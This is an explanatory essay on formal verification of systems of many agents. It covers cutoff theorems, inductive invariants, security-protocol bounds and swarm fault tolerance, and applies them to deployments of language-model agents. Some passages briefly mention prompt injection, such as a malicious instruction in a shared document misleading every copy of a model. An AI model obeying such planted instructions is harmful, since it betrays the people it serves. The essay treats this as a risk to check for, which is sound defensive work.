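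A group of agents voting on whether to run a dangerous command could meet these conditions if the surrounding software counts the votes. If agents can withdraw their votes, the count can fall and the argument no longer applies. The limit on faulty processes is also a strong assumption for language-model agents. With 500 agents, n > 3t allows at most 166 to misbehave, but if all the agents are copies of the same model, one malicious instruction in a shared document could mislead all 500.

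A related result covers algorithms in which all processes act together in rounds. In one, each process repeatedly broadcasts its value, 0 or 1, and keeps the smallest value it receives. Crashing processes can delay the spread of a 0 by passing it to only one other process per round, so with f faulty processes the 0 can take f+1 rounds to reach everyone. But the same final state is reachable in two rounds if all the intermediate processes receive the 0 at once. Konnov and colleagues found diameter bounds between 1 and 8 for the algorithms of this kind that they examined. Not every system in the class has such a bound, and the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case.

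*TACO* (2026) presents new tools for this kind of verification. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) extends the methods with steps that all processes take together, which lets an engineer replace a whole sub-algorithm with a single step. These joint steps make the general problem undecidable again. But if the algorithm's stages form m layers and every joint step moves the processes to a later layer, no run has more than m−1 joint steps, so a bounded check up to that number is complete.

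For one consensus algorithm, this reduced the checking time from 41 seconds to 0.03 seconds. Those times exclude checking that the simplified model keeps every relevant outcome of the original. That check took 52 seconds when done all at once and about 11 seconds when Eichler and Jacobs split it into two. An engineer also has to design the simplified model by hand, and Eichler and Jacobs leave algorithms that repeat over many rounds to future work.

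*Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and Rubin, 2026) addresses repeated rounds. Each process stores a round number that can grow forever, so even one process has infinitely many states. The paper translates the system into one with a finite number of counters, which violates each of the properties considered exactly when the original does. Existing tools then verified four algorithms, including the leader election in Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. The translated problem is still undecidable, so a tool might run forever on another algorithm without giving an answer.

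### Memory, budgets and changing goals

The translation by Bertrand and colleagues assumes that every round has the same structure and that processes use each message only in the round it belongs to. A long-running language-model agent breaks the second assumption, because a web page it read in the first hour can stay in its context or saved notes and affect what it does in the twentieth. If the formal model stores the full conversation, every new message produces a new state, so a search for new states will not end until the context is full.

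Replacing the conversation with a few facts reduces the number of steps needed, especially if those facts never change back. If the model has ten flags, such as "untrusted content has entered the context", and each can switch on but never off, any run has at most eleven stretches in which no flag changes. If the agents can reach any state available within a stretch in at most five steps, the reachability diameter is at most 11 × 5 + 10 = 65. This reasoning, which also applies to thresholds that stay crossed, fails if agents can delete notes or the software shortens old context, because flags can then switch off and a run may have to pass through up to 1,024 combinations of them.

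A budget can delay a failure until late in a run. If an agent may make 1,000 tool calls and mishandles running out, a check that starts with a full budget needs at least 1,000 steps to find the error. Cutting the budget to three calls makes the check feasible, but a clean result then applies only to agents with three calls. It is safer to let the check start with any remaining budget from 0 to 1,000. A few steps are then enough to reach the end of the budget, but the check will also raise some false alarms from combinations of budget and state that no real run would produce.

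Goals can also change during a run. In Anthropic's biology project, agents opened new tasks as they went, and in other deployments users may add instructions or connect new tools. If the changes are known in advance, the model can include them as steps, although each one may lengthen the runs that need checking. An unforeseen tool adds steps that the original check never explored, so the original diameter no longer applies. An inductive proof is easier to update. The engineer only has to show that the new steps preserve the strengthened invariant and that the system satisfies it at the moment of the change, regardless of how many steps the agents have taken.

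## Proving that a few agents can stand for any number

In the permission example, five agents can never reach level 5, but six can. A completed search with five agents cannot reveal this, because its model contains no sixth agent. An engineer responsible for 500 agents needs a proof that holds for any number of agents.

### The parameterized problem and the cutoff

Given an agent template and a property, the *parameterized verification problem* is to determine whether M(n), the model with n copies of the template, satisfies the property for every n. For any fixed n, a checker can in principle find the answer by exhaustive search, but it can't search infinitely many configurations.

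A *cutoff* lets a finite number of searches settle whether a property holds for every number of agents n. *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2000) defines a cutoff as a number c such that the property holds for every n exactly when it holds for every n up to c. *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness* (Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov, 2015) uses a stricter definition, which requires that for every n ≥ c, M(n) satisfies the property exactly when M(c) does.

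If the checks pass, both definitions extend the result to 500 agents, but they differ when a check fails. For example, the property "every request can get a review from a second agent" fails with one agent and holds with two or more. Under Emerson and Kahlon's definition, 1 is a cutoff, because the failure with one agent shows that the property does not hold for every n. Under the stricter definition, the smallest cutoff is 2, and the result for two agents is also the result for 500.

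Every invariant of every template has a cutoff in Emerson and Kahlon's sense. If some configuration violates the invariant, the size of the smallest such configuration is a cutoff, and if none does, 1 is a cutoff. This does not help an engineer who does not know which case applies. A *cutoff theorem* is useful because it gives a number that anyone can calculate from the template and the property.

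The check at the cutoff also has to cover runs of every length, because a 12-step check of six agents would still miss the violation.

### Why no method works for every template

Apt and Kozen proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986) that the parameterized problem is undecidable in general. Suzuki showed in 1988 that it remains undecidable even for identical agents that pass a token around a ring.

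*Model Checking Parameterised Multi-Token Systems via the Composition Method* (Aminof and Rubin, 2016) outlines Suzuki's idea. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a control unit and a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol. In the ring, one agent acts as the control unit, and each of the others stores the symbol in one cell. The agents use the token's value to communicate what the machine reads and writes and where it moves next.

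Each agent needs only a fixed number of states, but a ring of n agents has a memory of n−1 cells. A machine that eventually halts uses only finitely many cells, so a large enough ring can run it to the end, while a smaller ring runs out of cells first. If the machine never halts, no agent in any ring enters the state *halted*. The invariant "no agent enters the state *halted*" therefore holds for every n exactly when the machine runs forever, and Turing proved that no program can decide this for every machine. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) note in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* that a token with only two possible values is enough to make the problem undecidable.

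Therefore, no formula can give a sufficient number of agents to check for every template. If one could, a program could calculate that number, search all configurations up to it and so decide an undecidable problem. For example, if a machine needs a million cells before it halts, every check with fewer than a million agents passes, even though a larger ring violates the invariant. Cutoff theorems avoid this by restricting how agents interact and what the property can express.

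### Passing a token

Suppose agents take turns editing a shared file, and only the agent holding a token may write. When it finishes, it passes the token to the next agent in a ring. Emerson and Namjoshi proved in 1995 that such rings have small cutoffs if the token carries no information.

For properties of each single agent, such as "an agent that is waiting to write eventually does", *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) reduces the problem to a ring of two agents. For properties of every pair, such as "no two agents write at once", Aminof and colleagues credit Emerson and Namjoshi with a cutoff of four. Khalimov, Jacobs and Bloem cite a cutoff of five for one class of specifications. The engineer therefore has to use the cutoff that applies to the property being checked.

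The cutoff of four comes from the two gaps in the ring between the two agents in the property. As the token travels from the first agent to the second, it passes through either no other agents or at least one, and the same is true on the way back. Passing through 200 agents takes longer than passing through one, but this makes no difference to a property that does not count steps. One agent can therefore replace all the agents in each gap, which leaves the original two agents plus two replacements. The same reasoning gives a cutoff of 2k for a property of k agents.

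If the holder can pass the token to any other agent, there are no separate gaps, so one extra agent can represent all the others and the cutoff is k+1. Aminof and colleagues state both cutoffs on the assumption that the token keeps reaching every agent. They also correct an earlier paper that stated the 2k cutoff too generally. The 2k cutoff holds only for properties that do not mix "for every agent" with "there is an agent".

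Language-model agents rarely meet these conditions. If an agent hands over a summary of its work along with the token, the token carries information, and Suzuki's construction becomes possible again. Letting agents choose the recipient causes a similar problem. Aminof and colleagues prove that there is no cutoff for networks in general if agents can choose which direction to send the token.

An over-approximation can sometimes restore the conditions. The model drops the summary and lets the receiving agent act as if it had received any possible summary. It also lets the token go to any agent, regardless of which one the language model would have picked. If this model passes with k+1 agents, the result carries over to the real system at any size. However, the model produces more false alarms because it includes handovers that would never happen.

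### Steps that need another agent

Most agent systems do not rely on passing one token around. Emerson and Kahlon studied templates in which each step has a *guard*, a condition on the states of the other agents. In the permission example, the guard on the step from level i to level i+1 is "some other agent is on level i".

Their proof for guards of this kind has two halves. The first shows that adding an agent never removes a violation. The new agent can stay in its initial state, and it cannot block anyone there because the guards only require some agent to be present. A violation with six agents is therefore also possible with 500.

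The second half turns a violation in a large configuration into one in a small configuration. If one of 500 agents reaches level 5, a run with only six agents can reproduce this. The first of the six copies every move of the agent that reached level 5. The other five cover levels 0 to 4, one agent per level. Each copies the moves of whichever of the 500 agents reached its level first, then waits there for the rest of the run.

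Every step in the new run is possible. When an agent leaves level i in the large run, another agent is on that level, so some agent must have reached it earlier. In the small run, the agent assigned to level i has therefore already arrived and is still waiting there. If two agents copy the same move, they make it one after the other. Außerlechner and colleagues call this construction *flooding*.

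The violation is therefore possible with six or more agents but not with fewer, because reaching level 5 requires an agent at every level below it and an occupied level never empties. The smallest cutoff is six, and a two-agent check that finds no violation proves nothing about systems of six or more. If the unsafe level were 50 instead of 5, every check with up to 50 agents would pass, and the violation would first become possible with 51.

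General theorems give slightly higher numbers because they have to cover every template of a given size. Let b be the number of states in the template and k the number of agents the property mentions. Außerlechner and colleagues give a cutoff of b+k+1, which is 8 for the permission example. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, by Jacobs and Sakr, replaces b with the number of different guards, because one waiting agent per guard is enough. The permission example has five guards, so this cutoff is 7. Both cutoffs include an agent that may have to keep moving so that the run is infinite. An invariant does not need this agent, because its counterexamples are finite, so the second cutoff drops to 6.

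Emerson and Kahlon also found a much faster method for properties of single agents. It starts with a set that contains only the template's initial state. It then finds every step that starts from a state in the set and has a guard that names a state in the set, adds the states these steps lead to, and repeats until the set stops growing. Emerson and Kahlon prove that the final set contains exactly the states that an agent can reach in some configuration.

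In the permission example, the set starts as {0} and grows by one level per round until it contains all six levels. Five rounds are enough to show that some number of agents can reach level 5, without searching any configuration. If the step from level 3 to level 4 required another agent in the state "auditor", and no step led to that state, the set would stop at {0, 1, 2, 3}. This would prove the invariant for every number of agents. The time needed to compute the set grows only with the square of the template's size.

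### Steps that other agents can block

A guard can also require all the other agents to be in certain states. For example, an agent may start writing to a file only if no other agent is writing. Emerson and Kahlon assume that an agent in its initial state never blocks another agent, so idle agents can be ignored.

With guards of this kind, removing agents cannot disable a step. If two of 500 agents write at the same time, the engineer can delete the other 498 from the run, and the remaining two can still take every step they took before. A two-agent check of "no two agents write at once" therefore proves the property for any number of agents. The same check misses the violation in the permission example, but it is sufficient here because other agents can only block steps, not enable them.

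The proof depends on how the real system enforces the guard. In the model, an agent checks the state of every other agent and starts writing in a single step. If the real software queries 499 agents one by one, another agent may start writing between the first reply and the last. The engineer then has to model the queries and replies as separate steps, and the guards may no longer have the form the proof requires.

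Stuck agents are harder to handle, because removing an agent may free one that it was blocking. Liveness properties are also difficult. Most of them depend on *fairness*, which here means that every agent keeps moving, but flooding leaves agents waiting forever. Außerlechner and colleagues solve this by assigning two agents to each state that must stay occupied. One waits there while the other goes round a loop and returns, and then they swap. Agents waiting in a state that the large run eventually abandons also move on.

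Their cutoffs count copies of one template, alongside a single agent with a different template, such as an orchestrator:

| What the check asks | Guards of the form "some other agent" | Guards of the form "all other agents" |
|---|---|---|
| Does a property of k agents hold? | b + k + 1 | k + 1 |
| Does it hold if every agent keeps moving? | 2b + k − 1 | k + 1 |
| Can agents get stuck for good? | 2b − 1 | 2b − 2 |

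In the right-hand column, the second figure assumes that agents keep returning to their initial state. The third applies only if each guard excludes a single state and, under fairness, only if agents also keep returning to their initial state. Figures in this literature vary between papers, so it is best to use the latest version. Emerson and Kahlon's report of January 2000 gives b+1 for single-agent properties with "all other agents" guards, but Außerlechner and colleagues quote that result as 2b+1 before improving it to k+1, or two.

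Jacobs and Sakr use a protocol for shared data to show that the cutoff can depend on the property being checked. An agent may read if no other agent is writing, and may write if no other agent is reading or writing. The safety property, that nobody reads or writes while another agent writes, mentions two agents, so its cutoff is three. The cutoff for agents getting stuck is four, and a check finds that one agent can wait forever to write while others take turns reading, so that at least one is always reading. This failure takes three agents, one waiting to write and two reading, so a two-agent check can't find it. Jacobs and Sakr fix the protocol by not letting an agent ask to read while another is waiting to write. This extra guard raises the cutoff from four to six.

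If guards exclude several states at once, the number of agents that must be checked can grow quickly. Jacobs and Sakr construct a template in which an agent can get stuck with nine agents but not with eight. One agent can leave its state if no other agent is in a or b, or if no other agent is in c or d. To keep it stuck, the others must occupy at least one state from each pair at all times. Other guards force them to alternate instead of staying there, and each of the four states needs two agents that take turns. Larger versions of the template need 13 and 19 agents. Jacobs and Sakr prove that any general cutoff for this problem grows at least with the square of the number of states.

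### What the guard theorems leave out

The agents need not all have the same role. Emerson and Kahlon allow several templates with any number of copies each, so a model can have separate templates for planners, workers and reviewers. The model can also cover agents that start during a run by including them from the beginning in an initial state, "not yet started", that no guard requires and that blocks no other agent.

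But many agent systems need both kinds of guard. For example, an agent may need another agent's approval to change a file and also have to wait until nobody else is writing to it. Jacobs and Sakr note that the parameterized problem is undecidable in general for systems that combine the two kinds. Emerson and Kahlon (2003) show in *Model Checking Guarded Protocols* that, with guards of the form "all other agents", it can also become undecidable if the property counts steps. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rule such as "the next step after fetching personal data must anonymise it", although it may cover "no agent sends personal data before anonymising it".

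Most of these theorems also apply only to properties about a fixed number of agents, such as "no two agents hold the same credential". "At most half of the agents follow the same plan" does not qualify, because the number of agents it refers to grows with the deployment. Separate results cover some of the other properties. Jacobs and Sakr, for example, give cutoffs for checking whether all agents can be in a chosen set of states at once, if the guards have the form "some other agent".

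### A cutoff for one protocol

When no theorem applies to a protocol, an engineer can try to prove a cutoff for it. In *Automating and Mechanizing Cutoff-based Verification of Distributed Protocols*, Bhat and Nagar (2022) do this with a *simulation*, which matches every state of an arbitrarily large configuration L with a state of a small configuration C.

Their main example is a database that spreads its entries over many computers, called nodes. A node can transfer an entry to another node by message, which the network may lose or delay. The invariant is that no two nodes ever own the same entry. Suppose two nodes in L end up owning the same entry. Bhat and Nagar match the first with one node in C, and the second and all the remaining nodes with the other. Whenever a node in L does something that contributes to the violation, its counterpart in C does the same.

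The two-node configuration is a cutoff if three conditions hold:

- Every initial state of L matches an initial state of C.
- If L takes a step from a matched state, C can take zero or more steps to a state that matches the new one.
- If a state of L violates the invariant, so does the matching state of C.

Any violation in L would then also appear in C, so a complete check of C that finds no violation proves the invariant for every number of nodes. A solver proves the three conditions with the size of L left open.

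A program first guesses the matching. It takes the number of nodes from the invariant, which here refers to two. It then works backwards from the violation, collecting the actions that could have caused it, the conditions those actions require, and the actions that could have brought about those conditions. Only four of the database's eight actions matter. Losing a message is not one of them, because C can reach the same violation without losing the message. The solver rejects a wrong guess, so the mistake wastes time but does not produce a false proof.

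Such a guess fails in the permission example. The invariant there, "no agent is on level 5", mentions only one agent, so the program would first propose a configuration of one. The second condition then fails at the first move, because an agent on its own can never leave level 0. With six agents, the engineer can match states as in the flooding argument. One agent in C always stays on the same level as the agent in L that will reach level 5. Each time a new level up to 4 becomes occupied in L, one of the other five agents in C climbs to it. It has time to do so because the condition allows C several steps for each step of L.

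Bhat and Nagar proved cutoffs for seven protocols, with running times of 20 to 40 milliseconds each. Two nodes were enough for six of them. The program's guesses were correct for four protocols, and Bhat and Nagar adjusted the other three by hand. One of these three was two-phase commit, in which a group of nodes votes on whether to carry out a transaction. It needed a third node to take over the failures, because in L one node may fail while another votes yes, and a single node in C cannot vote after it has failed.

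These cutoffs limit only the number of nodes. One of the protocols is a lock server that keeps a queue of nodes waiting for the lock. In the simulation, the two-node configuration has a queue exactly as long as the large system's, with the same two nodes appearing in it many times. A check with two nodes and room for only three queue entries would therefore not be enough. Similarly, in an agent system, a proof that two agents can represent 500 does not show that eight messages can represent 8,000.

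Außerlechner and colleagues also mention "dynamic cutoff" methods, which search for a cutoff for one system and property. These methods can find smaller cutoffs than a theorem for a whole class of systems, but in 2015 they worked only for safety properties. Separate theorems cover security protocols and some models of multi-agent systems. In other cases, the cutoff is too large to check.

### Invariants guessed from small configurations

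An inductive proof can also cover any number of agents. The previous section used the condition "if an agent is on level i, every lower level has at least one agent" for five agents, but the proof did not depend on that number. The condition therefore holds for any number of agents after any number of steps, without needing a cutoff or a horizon. As a result, any configuration with fewer than six agents is safe.

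The hard part is finding the invariant, which Bhat and Nagar point out generally has to include almost every detail that prevents a violation. Small configurations can help because a checker can list all their reachable states. An engineer or a program looks for a pattern in those states, generalizes it to any number of agents, and uses a solver to check whether every permitted step preserves it.

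In every reachable state with two agents, no agent is above level 1. The solver rejects this as a general rule because three agents can go from (1,1,0) to (2,1,0). The reachable states for two to five agents fit a better pattern, "every agent's level is lower than the number of agents". This is true for every n, but the solver still rejects it because, like the bare invariant in the previous section, it allows unreachable states such as (4,4,0,0,0). The condition about lower levels rules out those states, and the solver accepts it.

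A rejection can therefore mean that the pattern is false, like "no agent is above level 1", or true but too weak. The engineer can tell which because (1,1,0) is reachable and (4,4,0,0,0) is not.

Several tools support this process for distributed protocols. With Ivy, the engineer proposes conditions, and the tool checks them for all sizes and shows a concrete failing step if there is one. I4 generates the conditions automatically. It runs a model checker on a small configuration and replaces the names of particular nodes in the resulting invariant with "for every node". IC3PO finds such general statements by using the fact that nodes are interchangeable, and moves to larger configurations if the first ones were too small.

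An older method, *invisible invariants*, also takes its candidate invariants from small systems. According to Außerlechner and colleagues, it then uses a special cutoff theorem to prove them for all sizes. This cutoff applies to the proof of the invariant, so the protocol itself does not need a known cutoff.

*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) uses the same cycle to construct programs. In one example, a robot has to keep travelling between the two ends of a track while wind pushes it off course, and the program has to work for every length of track. The tool first constructs programs for a few short tracks. It then looks for differences between these programs that it can express in terms of the length, and combines the programs into a single one with a candidate proof. If the proof fails for some length, the tool adds that length to its examples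 and tries again.

The parameter in this example is a length, not a number of agents, but the division between guess and proof is the same. The small cases and the generalization only supply a candidate. The final check covers every value of the parameter, however the candidate was produced. A language model could therefore supply the candidate, provided that a solver checks it and someone confirms that the property means what was intended.

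Because the general problem is undecidable, the cycle may never end, a limitation Maderbacher and Bloem state for their own tool. An engineer who stops the cycle early has a set of small configurations that passed and a pattern that fits them, but no proof for 500 agents.

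## When two agents are provably enough, and when they are not

For cryptographic protocols, two agents can provably stand for any number in most cases. These protocols are fixed exchanges of messages that let computers log in to one another, agree on keys or pass on secrets. Comon-Lundh and Cortier (2003) showed in *Security properties* that if an attack involving n agents exists, so does one involving at most b agents, where b is 2 in most cases. An agent here is any participant with a name and keys, such as a server. Software that passes credentials between language-model agents runs such protocols, so the theorem could cover part of an agent deployment.

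### Merging the names

The theorem assumes a Dolev–Yao attacker. According to Kleiner and Roscoe's *Modelling unbounded parallel sessions of security protocols in CSP*, this attacker can overhear and intercept every message, send fake ones, and act as any dishonest agent. It cannot break encryption, so it needs the right key to read an encrypted message.

Suppose agent A sends a password to agent B, encrypted so that only B can read it. B confirms by sending the password back, encrypted for whichever agent the message names as its sender. The sender's name is not encrypted, so an attacker can intercept A's message, replace A's name with that of a dishonest agent D, and forward it. B then encrypts the password for D, and the attacker can read it.

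Renaming every honest agent H and every dishonest agent D turns this three-agent attack into a two-agent attack. H sends a password to H, the attacker changes the sender's name to D, and H encrypts the password for D. Every step is still possible, and the password still leaks. The same renaming would reduce an attack with 300 honest and 200 dishonest agents to a two-agent attack.

The proof shows that every step of a run remains valid after the renaming. An agent accepts a message if parts of it equal the values the agent expects, and equal values stay equal when names merge. The attacker can still read everything it could read before, because it has D's keys, which now stand for the keys of all the dishonest agents.

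In general, an attack needs at most one more agent than the property mentions, as *Bounding the number of agents, for equivalence too* (Cortier, Dallon and Delaune, 2016) summarises the theorem. Secrecy needs two agents, one honest and one dishonest. The property "If B completes a session with A, then A took part in it" mentions two agents, so it needs three.

The argument depends on several conditions:

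- Agents may test whether two names are equal, but no step may require them to be different.
- The rules treat all honest agents alike and do not single one out by name.
- An agent may run the protocol with itself.
- A single run is enough to show a violation of the property.

Kleiner and Roscoe use almost the same condition on names. Merging names is safe if no agent needs two names to be different to make progress, and the attacker never needs this to deduce something. They allow comparisons with a few fixed names that are kept separate, and they think most protocols meet the condition.

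The condition that agents can run the protocol with themselves is easy to overlook. If the software in the password example stops agents from sending passwords to themselves, H cannot take the first step. A check with one honest and one dishonest agent would then pass, even though the attack still works with three agents.

Cortier and colleagues prove that if protocols can test whether names differ, no general method can calculate how many agents are enough, even for secrecy. Their proof uses the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle played with tiles. Each tile has one string of letters at the top and another at the bottom, and the player may use each tile any number of times. The aim is to lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom lines read the same. For example, the tiles a/ab and ba/a, laid in that order, spell "aba" on both lines. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether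 a solution exists.

In the protocol they construct, the attacker can build rows of tiles, and each tile carries an agent's name. The protocol reveals its secret only for a correct row in which all the names are different. An attack therefore needs at least as many agents as the shortest solution has tiles. As with Suzuki's token rings in the previous section, a general way to calculate how many agents are enough would solve an undecidable problem.

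### Two names, but any number of sessions

The theorem limits the number of agent names a check needs, but not the number of sessions or steps each agent runs. In the renamed password attack, H runs two sessions, one as sender and one as receiver. If we merge 300 honest agents into H, it may have to run hundreds of sessions. Cortier and colleagues call limiting the number of sessions unsound, because it can miss attacks.

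In *A Necessarily Parallel Attack*, Millen constructed an artificial protocol called ffgg and proved that an attacker can obtain its secret only if sessions overlap. *The ffgg Protocol*, the output of an attack-searching program called CPSA, lists the steps of the attack.

Agent A contacts agent B, and B replies with two new random numbers. A sends back both numbers and a secret, encrypted for B. B checks that the first number is the one it issued but does not check the second. B then publishes the second item in the message and sends all three items encrypted for itself, with the first item moved to the end.

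The attacker opens two sessions with B. B's first number is p in one session and q in the other. The attacker sends p and q to A as if they were a pair, and A replies with an encrypted message containing p, q and the secret. The session that issued p accepts this message, publishes q, and sends an encrypted message containing q, the secret and p. The attacker forwards that message to the session that issued q, which recognises q and publishes the next item, the secret.

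The attack works only if B has issued q before A writes its message and the session with q is still waiting when the other session replies. It fails if B finishes each session before starting the next, so a check with two agents and one session at a time would miss it. Several of the combined models in the AgentThread study allow only one MCP session, so they could not reveal this type of failure.

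Kleiner and Roscoe avoid a limit on sessions with an over-approximation. They add the honest agents' replies to the attacker's abilities instead of tracking every session. An attacker who has a valid first message can then obtain the matching second message as often as it likes, which has the same effect as unlimited parallel sessions. To keep the model finite, they merge the random numbers from these sessions into two values, one secret and one public. If the checker finds no attack, none exists within the assumptions about the attacker and the encryption. The method requires each session to have a fixed number of steps.

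Cortier, Dallon and Delaune (2022), in *A small bound on the number of sessions for security protocols*, give an algorithm that calculates which combinations of sessions need checking. Secrecy is undecidable when the number of sessions is unlimited, so the algorithm may return an infinite set. But for most basic protocols in the literature, it returned only about a dozen sessions. A tool that handles a fixed number of sessions can then prove such a protocol secure for any number.

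### Privacy needs more than two

A ballot is secret if an observer cannot distinguish an election in which Alice votes yes and Bob votes no from one in which their votes are swapped. A single run cannot show this, because it requires comparing two situations. Properties that compare two situations in this way are called *equivalence properties*.

Merging all the honest agents into one can hide a violation. Suppose an agent starts each session by sending its name unencrypted. An observer can then tell whether A or another honest agent, A′, is talking. If we merge A and A′ into H, the two situations become identical and the leak disappears from the model.

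Cortier and colleagues proved in 2016 that two honest and two dishonest agents are enough for checking equivalence properties. The result holds for protocols that use standard cryptography, stop silently when a test fails, and are deterministic, meaning that the attacker's actions fully determine what happens.

The proof again merges names, but it has to preserve the difference that a privacy attack relies on, which is a step or comparison that succeeds in one situation and fails in the other. Merging preserves the success but may turn the failure into a success too. With standard cryptography, keeping one suitable name separate is enough to prevent this. That name may belong to an honest or a dishonest agent, so the theorem allows for two agents of each kind.

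If the protocol sends an error message when a test fails, the proof may have to preserve a second failure, and the bound rises to three agents of each kind. Error messages can themselves leak information, as they did in a well-known attack on the French biometric passport. Many earlier checks used fewer agents than even the smaller bound requires. Most of the equivalence examples supplied with ProVerif, a widely used protocol checker, had only two or three agents.

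The theorem fails without its conditions. If an agent can respond to a failed test with more than a fixed error message, the number of agents needed can again be impossible to calculate, because of the tile puzzle. If the protocol is non-deterministic, merging names may give one situation new behaviours that match the other's, which hides the difference between them.

A third counterexample uses encryption in which decrypting with the wrong key gives a meaningless result instead of an error. Cortier and colleagues construct two messages from a list of pairs of names. The messages are equal if any pair contains the same name twice, and different otherwise. If the list contains every pair from a group of ten agents, an observer can distinguish the messages only when all ten names differ. Lists built from larger groups require more agents, so no fixed number is enough for all such protocols.

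A privacy claim that covers the replies of language-model agents usually fails the determinism condition, because the same message can receive different replies.

### Cutoffs for agents in a shared environment

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* studies agents that act in a shared environment. As in the previous section, the agents are copies of a finite template. Every configuration also contains exactly one environment, described by a second template. A step can involve one agent alone, one agent and the environment, or all the agents and the environment.

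In the main example, any number of trains share a tunnel with room for one. A train waits, enters the tunnel, leaves it, and later returns to wait again. The environment is a traffic light that turns red when a train enters and green when it leaves. The property is that a train in the tunnel always knows that no other train is there. In this logic, an agent *knows* something if it is true in every reachable state where the agent's local state is the same as its current one.

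Even systems this simple may have no cutoff that works for every property about two agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe a template in which an agent can go round a loop only after another agent has entered a certain state permanently, so every lap uses up one agent. For any proposed cutoff c, the property "if one agent completes c−1 laps, no other agent ever starts one" is true with c agents, because the laps use up all the others, but false with c+1.

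Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore look for a *simulation* between the agent template and the environment, starting by matching their initial states. From any matched pair, whenever an agent can reach a joint action through steps of its own, the environment must already allow that action, and the resulting states must match again. In the train example, a waiting train matches a green light and a train in the tunnel matches a red one. In the loop example, the condition fails at the start because an agent is ready to begin a lap but the environment does not allow it yet.

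If the condition holds, the environment is in the same state every time it switches from one agent to another through these joint steps. For example, the traffic light is green again after each train, whether two trains have passed or 200, so it cannot keep a count that would make larger systems behave differently.

Kouvaros (2015), in *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes three classes of system. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, summarise which joint steps each class allows and when Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method gives an answer:

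| Class | Who can act jointly with the environment | Does the method give an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| SFE | All agents of one template, or all agents | Always |
| SGS | One agent, or all agents | Only if a cutoff passes the simulation test |
| SMR | One agent, or two agents of different templates | Only if a cutoff passes the simulation test |

Agents in all three classes can also act alone. If the simulation test fails, the method stops without a verdict, even though the property may still hold for every number of agents. Kouvaros's checker, MCMAS-P, applies the procedure that suits the system. Kouvaros used it on protocols for shared memory and exclusive access, and on robot swarms that search for food or gather in one place.

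For safety properties, Felli and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no cutoff. It uses a solver to search backwards from the unsafe states without fixing the number of agents, but it is guaranteed to finish only if the rules and the property have a restricted form. In one of their examples, robots attack a position guarded by a cannon. The cannon blocks one of two routes and fires at the other, hitting at least one robot with every shot. A single attacker cannot get through, but if two arrive together, one may survive, which a check with one attacker would miss.

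### Swarms in which some robots fail

The *alpha algorithm* keeps a swarm of robots together without a leader. A robot counts as connected if at least α others are within range of its sensor. It moves forward while connected and turns back when disconnected. Once reconnected, it makes a random 90-degree turn and continues.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, model the algorithm on a grid whose opposite edges join. The environment counts the robots in each square only up to α+1, because higher numbers make no difference to the algorithm. The environment therefore has the same finite set of states for a swarm of any size.

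The checker tracks the robots that the property mentions and replaces the rest with one *abstract agent*, which records which local states contain at least one robot, but not how many. When a robot leaves a state, the checker explores both the case where the state is now empty and the case where other robots remain in it. The resulting model over-approximates every larger swarm, so a counterexample may be a false alarm. To settle such cases, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a cutoff by testing whether a system with a fixed number of robots can reproduce everything the abstract model does.

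Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, then added faulty robots to the model. These robots could turn the wrong way or fail to turn, misjudge whether they were connected, or fail to switch between moving forward and heading back. On a five-by-five grid, with a sensor range of 1 and α = 2, they checked whether every working robot knows that it will keep reconnecting. The checks passed for swarms of any size with one faulty robot in four, and failed with one in three.

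Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the algorithm tolerates any proportion below 33%. They report checks at one in four and one in three, but none at proportions in between, such as 30%.

Most cutoff theorems don't cover properties about a share of the agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio avoid this limit by putting the share in the model instead of the property. At the start of every run, the environment assigns working and faulty roles in a fixed rotation, so the swarm has the required proportion whatever its size.

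The checker explores every order in which the listed faults can occur, so the result holds even when they occur at the worst possible moments. It does not cover any other faults. A language-model agent that follows a malicious instruction can do much more than turn the wrong way, so the 25% figure is not a safety margin for such agents.

### Language-model agents and the conditions

Suppose 500 language-model agents edit one shared file, and the host software makes each agent obtain a lock before writing. The lock has the same structure as the traffic light, with "free" for green and "taken" for red. The lock can satisfy the conditions of these theorems even though the agents do not.

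Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method requires agents to be copies of one template or of a few. Their 2013 paper, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, acknowledges that this may seem a strong condition but considers it common in robotics and open systems. Agents that run on the same language model still differ in their prompts, tools and conversations. For the lock, these differences do not matter if the template lets every agent request, use and release it at any time, but differences in permissions do. Three roles can have three templates, but if each of the 500 agents has its own permissions, no two are copies, so the theorem does not reduce the number of agents that must be checked.

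A language model's memory is finite, but a template that included all of it would have too many states for any checker to explore. A context of 100,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts, and notes saved outside the context add more. To check the lock, the template needs to record only whether each agent is idle, waiting or writing, as long as no rule about the lock depends on what an agent has read or remembers.

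Anonymity fails if an agent learns to trust "agent 17" more than others, or if its prompt tells it to ignore a particular agent. Even if the host software treats all names alike, many sensible safety rules break the two-agent theorem. For example, "the reviewer must not be the author" requires two different names. If a checker merges all honest agents into one, no reviews can happen in the model, so the checker misses failures that occur after a review. A rule about one fixed agent, such as "only the orchestrator may approve payments", is easier to handle because the orchestrator can keep its own name while the others merge.

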